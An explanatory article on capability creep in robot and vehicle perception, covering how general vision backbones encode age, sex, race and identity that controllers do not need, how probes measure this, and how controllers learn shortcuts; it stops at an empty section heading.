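# Capability creep in AI perception: when vision modules give controllers more than the task requires

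## Perception modules, controllers and what passes between them

Capability creep in AI perception occurs when a controller can infer or act on more because its inputs contain more information than its task requires. The controller is the part of a robot or vehicle that chooses actions. It relies on vision software to turn camera images into data it can use, and that software often outputs far more than the locations of nearby people and objects. For example, a delivery robot has to avoid people on the pavement, but the data that reaches its controller may also contain cues to their age, sex, race or identity, none of which it needs.

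A controller can receive more information than its task requires without anyone intending it, because engineers often build these machines by attaching other components to the output of one large general-purpose vision model. The extra information matters for privacy because somebody may read it. It also matters for the machine's behaviour, because a controller can treat people differently only if something in its inputs distinguishes them. Withholding information is therefore an appealing way to keep a machine to its intended behaviour.

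### The parts of the system

Roboticists have traditionally built robots as pipelines. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that run on large pretrained models, describes a pipeline in which a perception module turns the surroundings into observations, planning and policy modules turn observations into an action, and further modules turn the action into motion. Middleware, such as the widely used Robot Operating System (ROS), carries messages between the modules. "Controller" can refer to everything downstream of perception that helps determine the action.

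The data come from a sensor: a camera, a radar, or a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Camera images then go into a perception backbone, a pretrained vision model whose internal features serve many tasks. The backbone outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image or a region of it. The individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning, but images with similar content get similar lists. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), a paper on spotting doctored photographs, describes one current backbone that divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and produces a list of 384, 768 or 1,024 numbers for each square, depending on the size of the model.

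A task head, usually a small network, converts the embedding into an answer to one question, such as where the people are. The interface is whatever the perception module passes to the controller, which may be a list of objects, a map, or the embedding itself.

A street robot that delivers food must avoid running into pedestrians. For each person, it needs position, velocity and physical size, which on flat ground take about seven numbers: two for position, two for velocity, and three for width, depth and height. If its controller instead receives a full embedding of 768 numbers for each person, there is a great deal of room for information about clothing, gait, age and facial appearance. The embedding is more than a hundred times as long, but this ratio does not measure the surplus exactly because many of the numbers convey overlapping information.

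Properties like these are unneeded attributes if the stated task can be done without them. Whether the task needs a property is partly a matter of judgement. A child may run off the kerb where an adult would wait, so a designer could argue that the task requires information about age, and should then say so in the specification.

Robots have good reason to carry many sensors. Serve Robotics, whose robots operate on American pavements, equips each one with three internal sensors and several cameras so that one can cover for another. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* describes a crash in which all three internal sensors failed at once and the glass of a Chicago bus shelter was hard to see on the robot's video. Removing sensors to protect privacy would lead to more collisions. Limiting what the perception module passes to the controller is more promising.

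Deployed vehicles use both rich and sparse interfaces. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes learned embeddings as a "rich interface between model components" in its driverless cars, alongside compact outputs such as objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road layout. A diagram by Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows an encoder turning camera, lidar and radar data into "objects, sensor embeddings", and a decoder further on producing driving actions. Both documents show that the street robot's arrangement is realistic, but neither establishes that the embeddings carry any particular personal attribute.

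### Why engineers reuse general backbones

An engineer could train a narrow pedestrian detector from scratch and use it for nothing else. Its output might still contain information the task doesn't require, because narrowly trained networks also learn attributes outside their training objective, an effect researchers call overlearning. The detector would also need its own labelled images, and the next task, such as finding kerbs, would need another model and another set of labels.

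General backbones avoid most of that labour. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from captioned pictures. Training pushed each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Meta's DINO family learns from images alone, largely by making different crops of the same picture produce matching outputs. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a model of this family with seven billion parameters, then kept its weights fixed for every later task. Using its features, they scored 66.1 out of 100 on COCO, a standard test of object detection, and 63.0 out of 100 on ADE20k, which tests how well a system labels every pixel of a scene. Both scores beat specialised pipelines whose builders had tuned the whole model to the task.

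Using a frozen backbone also reduces computation at run time, because one pass through it can feed several task heads. Siméoni and colleagues single this out as an advantage on edge devices, the small computers aboard a machine. They also compressed the large model into smaller ones that need less hardware. On the street robot, a single pass could supply the pedestrian detector, the kerb finder and a depth estimator.

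Each further task then takes very little extra training. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) attached a head of about 2.1 million trainable parameters to the frozen seven-billion-parameter model. The doctored-photograph detector is a more striking case, since nobody had trained DINOv3 to look for forgeries. However, its builders did adjust the backbone, either by retraining it or by inserting small trainable matrices, so their result doesn't prove that the frozen features were enough.

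Engineers use a backbone because it can help answer questions that were not anticipated when it was trained. These will include some that nobody wanted the street robot to be able to answer.

### Capability creep and function creep

"Capability creep" has no settled literature or standard definition. The older, related term "function creep" has plenty of literature, but the legal scholar Koops observed that scholars used it for years without defining it. *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". In other words, a system built for one purpose gradually comes to serve another, and the change has already happened by the time anyone objects. Lageson (2026), in *Criminal Data Function Creep*, applies the idea to criminal records and the automated background checks that now draw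 on them.

Police have used video from cameras meant to steer delivery robots. According to 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*, published in 2023, two men tried to steal a Serve robot in Los Angeles, and the company gave police the robot's video, first voluntarily and later under subpoena. The video helped convict both men, and a detective on the case said police could not have identified them without it. A more benign use is under consideration in West Hollywood, where, Roads & Bridges' *Your Burrito Robot Might Be Mapping the Future of City Sidewalks* reports, officials are considering whether navigation data from such robots could show where pedestrians face higher risks.

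In these cases people found a new use for a system, but capability creep requires neither a new use nor a decision by anyone. The street robot may only ever deliver food, but once somebody connects the embedding to the controller, the controller has the means to tell a child from an adult. This surplus information makes function creep easier because the data for a new purpose is already available.

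In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz objects to treating creep as an aberration, arguing that algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed and that the belief that design can control their use lets creep happen. One of Kornweitz's cases involves no technical change. When the World Food Programme announced a partnership with the data firm Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared for their safety because of what the aid database might now be used for. The objection applies strongly to any company that promises restraint, and it is one reason data protection law ties personal data to stated purposes. It applies less to a fixed interface, since a controller cannot use a field it never receives, but the company can add fields to the interface in its next software update.

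### Encoded, exposed, used

Arguments about what a machine "knows" about people tend to conflate conditions that need separate evidence. An attribute is encoded if someone can recover it from the backbone's features. For example, age is encoded if a simple classifier can sort children from adults using the street robot's embeddings.

Information is exposed if it passes from the perception module to the controller. For example, a robot that passes each person's full embedding to the controller exposes their age. Reducing the embedding to position, velocity and extent first removes most of the age cues, though extent includes height, which still hints at age.

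A controller uses information from a perception module if that information changes what the controller does. To test whether it uses a pedestrian's apparent age, an engineer could hold the pedestrian's position, velocity and extent fixed, alter only the cues to age, and watch whether the robot takes a different path.

A network can encode information without using it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy on language models. They built training data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, so that the property could not help with the task, and found that a classifier could still learn to read the property from the trained model's features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining neural networks, also notes that a representation can hold information that later computation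 never uses, including leftovers from earlier processing. The evidence comes from text, but the reasoning is not specific to text.

A current dispute shows how easily the conditions are confused. On October 9, 2026, two Chicago customers filed lawsuits alleging that robots from Serve and a rival, Coco Robotics, had scanned their faces and hands without consent. Oberoi, in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers' hands and face data*, reports that both companies deny the claims. Coco says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago, while Serve says that it "does not use that data to identify individuals". Serve's denial doesn't address whether the recordings contain enough to identify someone or who else can access them. The complaint against Serve alleges that the company licenses video and lidar data to third parties.

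### Who can exploit the surplus

If engineers train a controller on examples or rewards, training will strengthen its response to anything in the input that helps predict success, even if no one meant the controller to use it.

The other is a person who reads the interface, either an outsider or the robot's operator. This reader can learn a passer-by's age from an embedding even if the controller ignores that information. Gong and colleagues collect several demonstrations of how such readers gain access. Poorly protected ROS 2 traffic can leak the contents of messages and who sends what to whom. Robots that send pictures to a cloud service for object detection can reveal more of the scene than detection requires. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this, because the service still receives the picture.

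Two of the survey's cases involve information that few designers would have thought to protect. In the LidarPhone attack, researchers used a robot vacuum's lidar as a microphone. Speech makes nearby objects vibrate, which changes the strength of the laser light they reflect, and the attackers could infer spoken digits from the raw readings. Another group found that the embeddings personalised to individual surgeons in a surgical robot's model contained enough information about each surgeon's style and skill to tell them apart.

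Defending against the controller takes different measures from defending against a human reader. Encryption may stop an eavesdropper on the robot's network, but the controller still receives the same inputs. Training the controller to disregard age does not stop an eavesdropper from reading it. If the perception module never sends the information, neither the controller nor the eavesdropper can get it, at least at that point in the system.

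### Reading an embedding with a probe

To test whether an embedding encodes an attribute, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to read the attribute from the embedding. For the street robot, they would collect pictures of pedestrians, have people label each pedestrian as a child or an adult, run the pictures through the frozen backbone, train the probe on some of the resulting embeddings and test it on the rest. A linear probe, the simplest common type, multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold.

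Accuracy, the share of correct answers, means little without a baseline. If 900 of 1,000 pedestrians are adults, a program that always answers "adult" is right 90 percent of the time without using its input. A probe that scores 91 percent on the same pedestrians barely improves on that, but 91 percent on an even mix of children and adults would be strong evidence. Belinkov also describes stricter comparisons. Some researchers run the same probe on a randomised version of the network and find that it still recovers a good deal from random features. Others scramble the labels to measure how well the probe does by memorisation alone.

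The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the majority problem. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen child a higher "child" score than a randomly chosen adult, with ties counting as half. If two children score 0.9 and 0.4, and three adults score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six possible child-adult pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The program that always answers "adult" gives everyone the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 however many adults are in the crowd.

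*Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a probe's success is good evidence that the information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that the information is absent. The probe may have been too weak to find it. An AUC near 0.5 from a linear probe therefore does not prove that the street robot's embeddings contain no information about age, because the controller that receives them may be a deep network, which can combine the numbers in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

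## Why vision models encode attributes their task does not need

Even a narrowly trained vision model is prone to overlearning, or learning to encode attributes its task does not need. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (Song and Shmatikov, 2019) named the effect and demonstrated it in networks that are tiny by today's standards. This matters to anyone who reuses a backbone, because a model's training task is a poor guide to what its embeddings encode.

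### Race and identity in a gender classifier

Song and Shmatikov trained a small network to classify faces by gender, using images from UTKFace shrunk to 50 by 50 pixels. UTKFace contains more than 23,000 face images labeled by age, gender and race. The network was right 90.38% of the time. Gender and race are almost unrelated in this collection. Their Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), is 0.035, so knowing the network's answer about gender barely helps in guessing race.

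The network's last layer before the answer turns each face into 64 numbers. A probe using these numbers predicted the correct race 62.18% of the time, compared with 42.52% for always guessing the most common one.

A second gender classifier was trained on 74,000 pictures of 500 people from the FaceScrub dataset. A probe on its last layer identified the person in 33.65% of cases, against 1.42% by guessing. Another network was trained to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes, and a probe on its features identified which of 365 kinds of scene a photograph showed with 31.03% accuracy, against 1.37% by guessing. This is less surprising, since kitchens and beaches differ in ways that help distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes. A stranger result came from a network trained to identify people from crops of their heads. Its features also showed whether two heads came from the same photograph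 (87.95% accuracy, against 68.50% by guessing), presumably through lighting and bits of background.

None of these probes is reliable. For both race and identity, the probe's accuracy was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Still, the identity probe had to pick one person out of 500, so this is a lot to recover from a network with only two possible outputs.

Song and Shmatikov's most telling experiment removed racial variety from the training data. They trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and then tried to predict race from the classifiers' features on a mixed set. Accuracy was 61.95% for the classifier trained only on White faces, 61.99% for Black, 60.85% for Asian and 60.81% for Indian. The features separated the races almost as well as before. Curating the training set is therefore no defence, and it complicates attempts to remove race during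 training, because the data would contain no examples of racial differences.

This result has two possible explanations. Training may have built general face features that happen to separate races. Or the network may never have discarded the information, since skin tone is in the pixels and the training objective does not penalise a layer for passing it on. Song and Shmatikov compared their probe with guessing, not with a probe on an untrained network, so their figures for race fit either explanation.

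Another of their experiments supports the first explanation for identity. They kept the early, pattern-detecting layers of the gender classifier, added new upper layers, and trained the network to recognise people using only 2 to 10% as much data as the original set. It beat a network trained from scratch on the same images by 7 to 15 percentage points. When they did the same for race, the advantage was between 0.25 and 4.7 points. So training on gender had produced features that help to identify people, though perhaps not much that helps to classify race.

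The cause makes no difference to a downstream controller, because the embedding contains the attribute either way. Whether a model acts on the attribute is a separate question; *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) found similar leakage in models trained on biased data and on balanced data.

### How the extra information gets in

Song and Shmatikov trained pairs of networks on the same faces, one to predict gender and the other to predict race or identity, and compared them layer by layer to find out where in the network this happens. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, scores two layers highly if they arrange the same images in a similar way, even if the individual activations differ. The lower layers of the two networks were very similar, and became so very early in training. Lower layers mostly respond to simple local patterns such as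 edges and patches of colour, which are useful for almost any question about a face. On FaceScrub, even the upper layers resembled each other.

Song and Shmatikov conjecture that a network trained on complex data learns features more general than its task, because a few simple cues are not enough to sort a great variety of faces into two classes. They trained one gender classifier on pictures of 50 people and another on the same number of pictures of 500 people. The features of the 50-person classifier stayed closer to their random starting values. This supports the conjecture only modestly, since distance from the starting values doesn't measure how well race or identity can be read from the features.

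*Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) later varied the task rather than the people, comparing networks that sorted satellite images into 62 classes with networks that sorted them into 4. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of embeddings varies most, needed 25 directions to reach the study's threshold for the 62-class networks and 3 for the 4-class ones. A narrower task seems to produce simpler features, with less room for information the task does not need.

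General backbones, by contrast, are trained on enormous and varied collections so that their features will be broad. "Overlearning" does not quite describe CLIP, because its training captions often mention the attributes in question. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, gives the example of a caption about a woman in a red evening gown. Encoding sex directly helps a model match such captions to pictures. DINO models are trained without captions, but they have to produce matching outputs for different crops of one picture, and a person's apparent age or sex can be visible in both crops. By this reasoning, a backbone should encode more surplus information than Song and Shmatikov's classifiers. The difference depends on the attribute, and for identity it is smaller than one might expect.

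### Face matching with general backbones

In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four general encoders can match faces. They compared CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD (a model that finds copied or edited pictures) with two dedicated face-recognition models, ArcFace and AdaFace. The researchers work at Persona, an identity-verification company, and have a stake in the answer: their paper describes a demand for image embeddings from firms that want to detect fraud but, for legal reasons, cannot use face recognition.

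To decide whether two pictures show the same person, software computes a similarity score and accepts the pair if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the false-accept rate (the share of different-person pairs accepted) and the true-accept rate (the share of same-person pairs accepted). A true-accept rate therefore means little without the corresponding false-accept rate. George and colleagues aimed for a false-accept rate of 1 in 10,000, which is at the lenient end of the range that operators of large systems want. At that rate, a delivery company that compared one passer-by with 10,000 strangers should expect about one false match.

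They used two sets of celebrity photographs, CelebA-20 and VGGFace2-20, with 20 pictures of each person. They trained a linear probe on 320 people, chose the threshold using another 80 and tested on a further 80. This is a harder test than Song and Shmatikov's, in which the probe had already seen other pictures of the same 500 people. It is also closer to what a street robot would face, since most passers-by are new to it. The table gives the true-accept rates as ranges across probes trained on 1, 4 or 16 pictures per person.

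| Encoder | CelebA-20 | VGGFace2-20 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16.4–19.8% | 3.5–14.1% |
| DINOv2 | 4.5–5.7% | 1.5–5.0% |
| DINOv3 | 4.5–6.8% | 3.1–9.6% |
| SSCD | 6.6–9.8% | 1.2–4.5% |
| ArcFace | 93.7–94.0% | 70.7–80.1% |
| AdaFace | 93.6–94.2% | 31.5–66.1% |

On CelebA-20, a linear probe detected at most one in five same-person pairs from CLIP embeddings and fewer than one in ten from DINO embeddings. Replacing the probe with a small neural network raised the detection rate to between 18.3% and 26.9% for CLIP but left it below 6% for both DINO models. George and colleagues also ran four attacks that try to reconstruct a face from its embedding, and counted a success when a separate face-recognition model matched the result to the same person. The attacks succeeded 67% to 100% of the time against face-recognition embeddings and at most 9% of the time against the general ones.

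These numbers are imprecise. CelebA-20 supplied only about 6,400 different-person pairs, so a single false accept already amounts to a rate of 1.6 in 10,000, and the test cannot measure its target rate. A second run of the same linear test in the paper, with fewer repetitions, gave 7.3% for CLIP instead of 19.8%. These uncertainties are too small to close the gap between the general encoders and ArcFace, but they make the exact figure for CLIP unreliable.

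General encoders score much better at a looser threshold. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks*, Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues (2025) evaluated 41 models and reported a true-accept rate of 96.77% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of news photographs, with no fine-tuning. Their false-accept rate was 1%, a hundred times Persona's target. At that rate, the delivery company with its 10,000 strangers would get about a hundred false matches for every passer-by. The rate is too high for picking someone out of a city, but it may be low enough for deciding which of six people at a crossing was there a minute ago. The photographs and many of the models also differ between the two studies, so the threshold may not explain the whole gap.

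These backbones therefore encode identity, but too weakly to reliably identify strangers from their faces. Knowing that a robot runs on DINOv3 is not enough to conclude that it can recognise people.

George and colleagues also made face-swapped pictures, which put a different face into the same scene, and compared them with pictures of the original person elsewhere. As they revealed more of the background, the general encoders began to match the scene rather than the person, while the face-recognition models still matched the person. A general encoder's embedding may therefore do badly at matching someone's face across a year but still link two sightings on the same afternoon, because the coat and the street corner are the same.

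### Leakage by attribute and by model

Embeddings from a backbone that is poor at identifying people can still reveal their sex. Sony and colleagues found that a simple classifier on these embeddings could extract gender and ethnicity from faces "with reasonably high accuracy". *Analyzing Character Representation in Media Content using Multimodal Foundation Model* (2025) trained simple classifiers on CLIP embeddings of faces from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, gender and age. Their performance was comparable to the best results on that dataset, which are 97.5% for gender and 62.28% for age group.

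Age usually scores worst in such tests. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) trained linear probes to sort faces into 126 combinations of race, age and gender. In the layer it examined for typical errors, the most common mistakes had the right race and gender but the wrong age group. Part of the reason is surely that people near the boundary between two age groups look alike, as a 49-year-old and a 50-year-old do. For a street robot, the distinction more likely to matter is between children and adults. That distinction is far coarser, so a low score on ten-year bands is weak evidence about whether a controller could make it from the robot's embedding.

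Medicine provides the clearest evidence that one test cannot substitute for another. Hospitals sometimes share embeddings of brain scans instead of the scans, hoping to protect patients' privacy. *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI* (Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues, 2026) tested five pretrained encoders on two collections of scans, OASIS-2, with 150 people, and MIRIAD, with 69. Everyone in both collections was scanned on several occasions.

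They ran two tests on the same embeddings. In the first, they found the most similar other scan for each scan and counted a success if both came from the same person. Guessing would succeed about 1% of the time. In the second, they trained a probe to predict recorded sex and tested it on people who were not in its training data. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for women and for men, so always giving the same answer would score 50%.

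| Encoder | Training images | Same person found (OASIS-2 / MIRIAD) | Sex (OASIS-2 / MIRIAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | Brain scans | 92.1% / 99.4% | 67.7% / 69.5% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | Brain scans | 66.5% / 97.1% | 70.1% / 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | Brain scans | 57.6% / 97.3% | 90.9% / 95.5% |
| DINO-ViT | Everyday photographs | 82.4% / 97.5% | 78.9% / 87.2% |
| SAM-Med3D | Scans of many organs | 13.9% / 77.5% | 86.3% / 88.5% |

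AnatCL was the best at re-identifying people, but its embeddings revealed sex least accurately. SAM-Med3D was the worst at re-identification, yet its embeddings revealed sex in well over 80% of cases. A hospital that tested only for re-identification would have picked SAM-Med3D as the safe choice.

The five encoders differ in architecture, training data and preprocessing, so the table cannot show which of these matters. Preprocessing is one candidate, because the AnatCL pipeline warps every brain towards a common template, which may remove size differences that help distinguish men from women.

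The DINO-ViT row is the most relevant to general backbones. The model is an early member of the DINO family and was trained without medical images, but it matched patients better on OASIS-2 than two of the three encoders built for brains. This is consistent with the Persona audit, because finding the nearest of a few hundred scans is much easier than accepting a pair at a strict threshold, and medical scans vary less than photographs do. Brains are also so distinctive that almost any faithful description of one will identify its owner. Using just 15 anatomical measurements instead of an embedding, Bajar and colleagues found the right person 75% of the time on OASIS-2 and 99.9% on MIRIAD.

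Face recognition models encode attributes beyond identity, including gender and ethnicity. In *TEMPER*, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested ArcFace embeddings before any attempt to remove attributes from them. Their strongest probe predicted gender with 96.0% balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) and distinguished four ethnic groups with 90.0% (chance is 25%). ArcFace was not trained to predict either attribute, but training a network to tell people apart rewards it for encoding any visible trait in which they differ.

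These figures depended heavily on the choice of probe. A linear probe got gender right only 65.1% of the time, while a neural network with four hidden layers reached 95.8% on the same embeddings. Öztürk and colleagues therefore tried four kinds of probe and reported the best result.

The pattern also appears outside vision models. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) probed embeddings used to verify people by their behaviour. Demographic leakage was 86.1% and 94.8% for two voice models, but only 62 to 69% for models of typing and touchscreen use.

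### Whole people and street scenes

Nearly all the evidence about photographs of people so far comes from faces, often close up and well lit. A delivery robot, however, sees pedestrians at a distance, partly hidden or from behind. Its designer would want to know whether a general backbone's embeddings of pedestrians in street scenes encode age, sex or race, but no study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have probed for this.

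The closest work concerns person re-identification, which means finding the same person again in footage from another camera, usually from the whole body. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (Metz, Hill and colleagues, 2025) analysed four networks trained for this on 1.9 million images of 4,788 people. The embeddings encoded gender, the angle of view and the dataset each picture came from. The networks could also identify faces to some extent, though they had not been trained on faces specifically. In *AttriBE* (2026), such embeddings expressed body mass index most strongly, followed by the camera's vertical angle, gender and the horizontal angle. Body mass index grew stronger in the deeper layers. These results show that networks can pick up personal attributes from whole-body pictures, but these networks were trained to tell people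 apart, unlike a general backbone.

Balasubramanian tested general backbones on whole people, though only for identity. In the test, the model receives a picture of someone and ranks a gallery of pictures by similarity to it. The score, mean average precision, is 100% if every other picture of that person ranks ahead of everyone else's. Across nine datasets, CLIP scored between 0.1% and 2.7% and DINOv2 between 0.3% and 4.7%. SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, scored between about 1% and 15%, with its best result on photographs of celebrities. Balasubramanian attributes that result to the model's training data, which probably included pictures of the same celebrities. If so, CelebA-20 and other celebrity benchmarks may overstate how well a backbone can recognise an ordinary pedestrian.

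The low scores don't rule out identity information, because Balasubramanian compared the raw embeddings directly and trained no probe, so identity could be present in a form that plain similarity misses. CLIP-ReID, a version of CLIP retrained for re-identification, scored 66.2% on the surveillance dataset it was trained on and 50.6% on another, while plain CLIP scored below 1% on both. Retraining changes the features, so these results don't prove that the frozen features already held the information. They do show that a low score offers little protection if someone can train the backbone further.

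## How a controller comes to use an attribute it was never meant to have

A controller can start using an unneeded attribute in three ways, none of which requires changing the perception backbone. Training may reward this use because the attribute happens to predict the right answer in the training data. A user may ask for it if the system takes commands in ordinary language. Or an engineer may attach a new head to features that already encode the attribute.

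### Training data that reward a shortcut

A task head usually starts with random weights. For each training example it makes a prediction, and the training procedure adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This procedure doesn't distinguish the cues the designer intended from any others. If some combination of numbers in the embedding tracks age, and age improves the predictions beyond what the other numbers provide, the head will come to depend on that combination.

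Suppose human operators drove the street robot to collect training data. They passed most of the children on one street outside a school, where they drove slowly because the paving was broken. A controller trained to copy them can fit this data by slowing down for children. It would then slow down for children on smooth pavements and go too fast over broken ones when no children were nearby.

Researchers call a rule like this a shortcut. They usually look for one by erasing the attribute from the embedding, in the simplest case by deleting the directions along which it varies, then retraining the head and checking whether its performance drops. In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) argues that such a drop is ambiguous, based on heads that diagnose disease from the frozen features of medical and general backbones. Glaucoma, for example, becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and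 ageing change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Deleting age could make the diagnosis less accurate because the head had been treating old-looking eyes as diseased, which is a shortcut. It could also do so because glaucoma and ageing look partly alike in the embedding, which Sharma calls overlap, so the deletion removed real evidence of disease.

To distinguish a shortcut from overlap, Sharma makes age and sex useless as predictors by pairing each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and within two years of the same age. Sharma retrains the head on these pairs alone, then erases age and sex again. Erasure should still reduce accuracy if there is overlap, but not if the head had been using a shortcut. Deleting any two directions can reduce accuracy a little, so Sharma also deletes directions built from randomly reassigned ages and sexes, and counts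 only the loss beyond that. Sharma repeats the procedure with 20 different random pairings in case one gives a fluke result.

Erasure without matching lowered the AUC in all 12 combinations of backbone, dataset and disease. After matching, no remaining loss exceeded 0.005, the smallest loss the test can reliably detect, so Sharma attributes all 12 original losses to shortcuts. The table shows the six results for glaucoma. R² is the share of the variation in age that a linear probe can explain from the embedding.

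| Dataset | Backbone | Age encoded (R²) | AUC lost when age and sex are erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA | RETFound | 0.65 | 0.057 |
| PAPILA | DINOv2 | 0.34 | 0.090 |
| PAPILA | Dual-IFM | 0.48 | 0.032 |
| ODIR-5K | RETFound | 0.18 | 0.022 |
| ODIR-5K | DINOv2 | 0.11 | 0.008 |
| ODIR-5K | Dual-IFM | 0.08 | 0.021 |

Within each dataset, the backbone that encodes age best is not reliably the one whose head depends on age most. On PAPILA, DINOv2 encodes the least age, but its head loses the most performance without it. That ranking is uncertain because the comparison covers only three backbones per dataset and PAPILA has just 420 eyes. The difference between the datasets is more certain. DINOv2 has the same frozen weights in both, yet its head lost about eleven times as much performance on PAPILA as on ODIR-5K. Age is a good cue in PAPILA because the healthy patients are younger than the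 glaucoma patients, while in ODIR-5K age is only weakly associated with glaucoma.

A successful probe shows that a head could use an attribute. Whether it does depends largely on the head's training data, which the backbone's developer may never see.

Sharma checked the test on cases with known answers. Swapping in younger healthy patients nearly doubled the loss from erasure on all patients but barely changed the loss after matching, as it should. Shifting the diseased patients' features along the age direction to create an overlap did produce a loss after matching, but a small one. In one run, erasure caused a loss of 0.125 on all patients but only 0.007 after matching, because the retrained head rebuilt much of the deleted signal from other numbers. The test could therefore miss a modest real overlap. It also falsely indicated an overlap in three of six DINOv2 trials where Sharma had planted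 a pure age shortcut. PAPILA had only 79 matched pairs, too few to match on sex as well as age.

A shortcut may not show up in accuracy alone. When Sharma partly retrained RETFound on PAPILA, its AUC hardly changed, going from 0.826 to between 0.827 and 0.837. But among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

Erasing demographic information can also change which patients a diagnostic head gets wrong. In *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained heads on chest X-ray embeddings and measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a head calls ill patients healthy. With BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style medical model, the rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group, used as the reference. Erasing age, sex and race reduced this gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, a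 version of DINOv2 further trained on X-rays, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. But with BiomedCLIP, erasure moved the rate for patients aged 80 and over from 2.7 points below the reference group's to 3.5 points above it.

These heads evidently used something that erasure removed. Askari and Golnari did not match patients, so Sharma's ambiguity remains. The heads may have treated youth as a sign of health, or some signs of disease may resemble signs of age.

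In the title of Askari and Golnari's paper, "exposure" means membership leakage, which lets an attacker work out whether a particular patient's records were in the training data. It does not refer to what crosses an interface. They measured leakage by training 200 heads for each setup, each on a random half of the patients, and comparing how the heads scored patients they had and had not trained on. If strong demographic encoding increased leakage, it should have been highest for patients whose age, sex and race were easiest to read from the embeddings. On CheXpert, one of two X-ray collections in the study, all 72 associations between encoding and leakage were statistically equivalent to zero. On the other, NIH ChestX-ray14, six of 28 fell outside the limit for equivalence, but in those cases stronger encoding of age went with less leakage. Erasure left leakage essentially unchanged, so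 a company that erased age from its embeddings might make its controller fairer without making it harder to detect whose records were in the training data.

### Causal confusion in controllers that imitate

Unlike a diagnostic head's score, a controller's action changes what it sees next, so a shortcut can reinforce itself. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies this problem. Imitation learning trains a controller to reproduce what an expert did in each recorded situation, and causal confusion occurs when the controller learns to respond to something that accompanied the expert's action but did not cause it.

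The main example in "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the camera can see the dashboard, a controller can match the driver's braking almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on. This controller does very well on recordings but fails on the road, because the light comes on only after somebody brakes and there is no longer a driver to brake first. A controller that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian in front of the car.

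"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reports experiments with simple control tasks and Atari games in which controllers that received the expert's previous action as an extra input performed worse than controllers that didn't. The paper also discusses a driving experiment in which a controller that received past observations predicted human drivers' recorded actions better, but had more collisions when it drove. Successive actions tend to be alike, so a controller can often predict a recorded action by repeating the one before it. When the controller is driving, the previous action is its own, so it repeats its own mistakes.

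More recordings of the same kind do not solve the problem, because they contain the same correlation. De Haan and colleagues trained one controller that could work with any subset of its inputs. To find the right subset, they gathered information that the original recordings lacked, either by asking the expert about situations in which the subsets led to different actions or by letting the controller act with different subsets and measuring how well it did.

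Later work has found that a controller may need the input that causes the trouble. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla and colleagues described an "inertia problem". A stationary car usually stays stationary in recordings, so the controller learns that low speed predicts no acceleration and has trouble setting off again. Yet a driving controller needs speed as an input. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) kept the past observations but trained the controller's internal features to exclude information about the previous action, except where it was needed to predict the next one.

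*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reported the opposite failure in a newer type of robot controller, which made too little use of its past actions. Training the controller to predict those actions as well as future ones improved it. So extra input does not always make imitation worse, and a designer has to run the controller to find out whether it does.

None of these studies involved age, sex or race, but the same error can occur with any input that correlates with the expert's actions without causing them. The street robot's operators could easily act in ways that correlate with the presence of children. Passing fewer inputs to the controller removes some chances for this error, but removing an input that the expert relied on would push the controller towards whatever correlated cues remained.

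### Commands that name a trait

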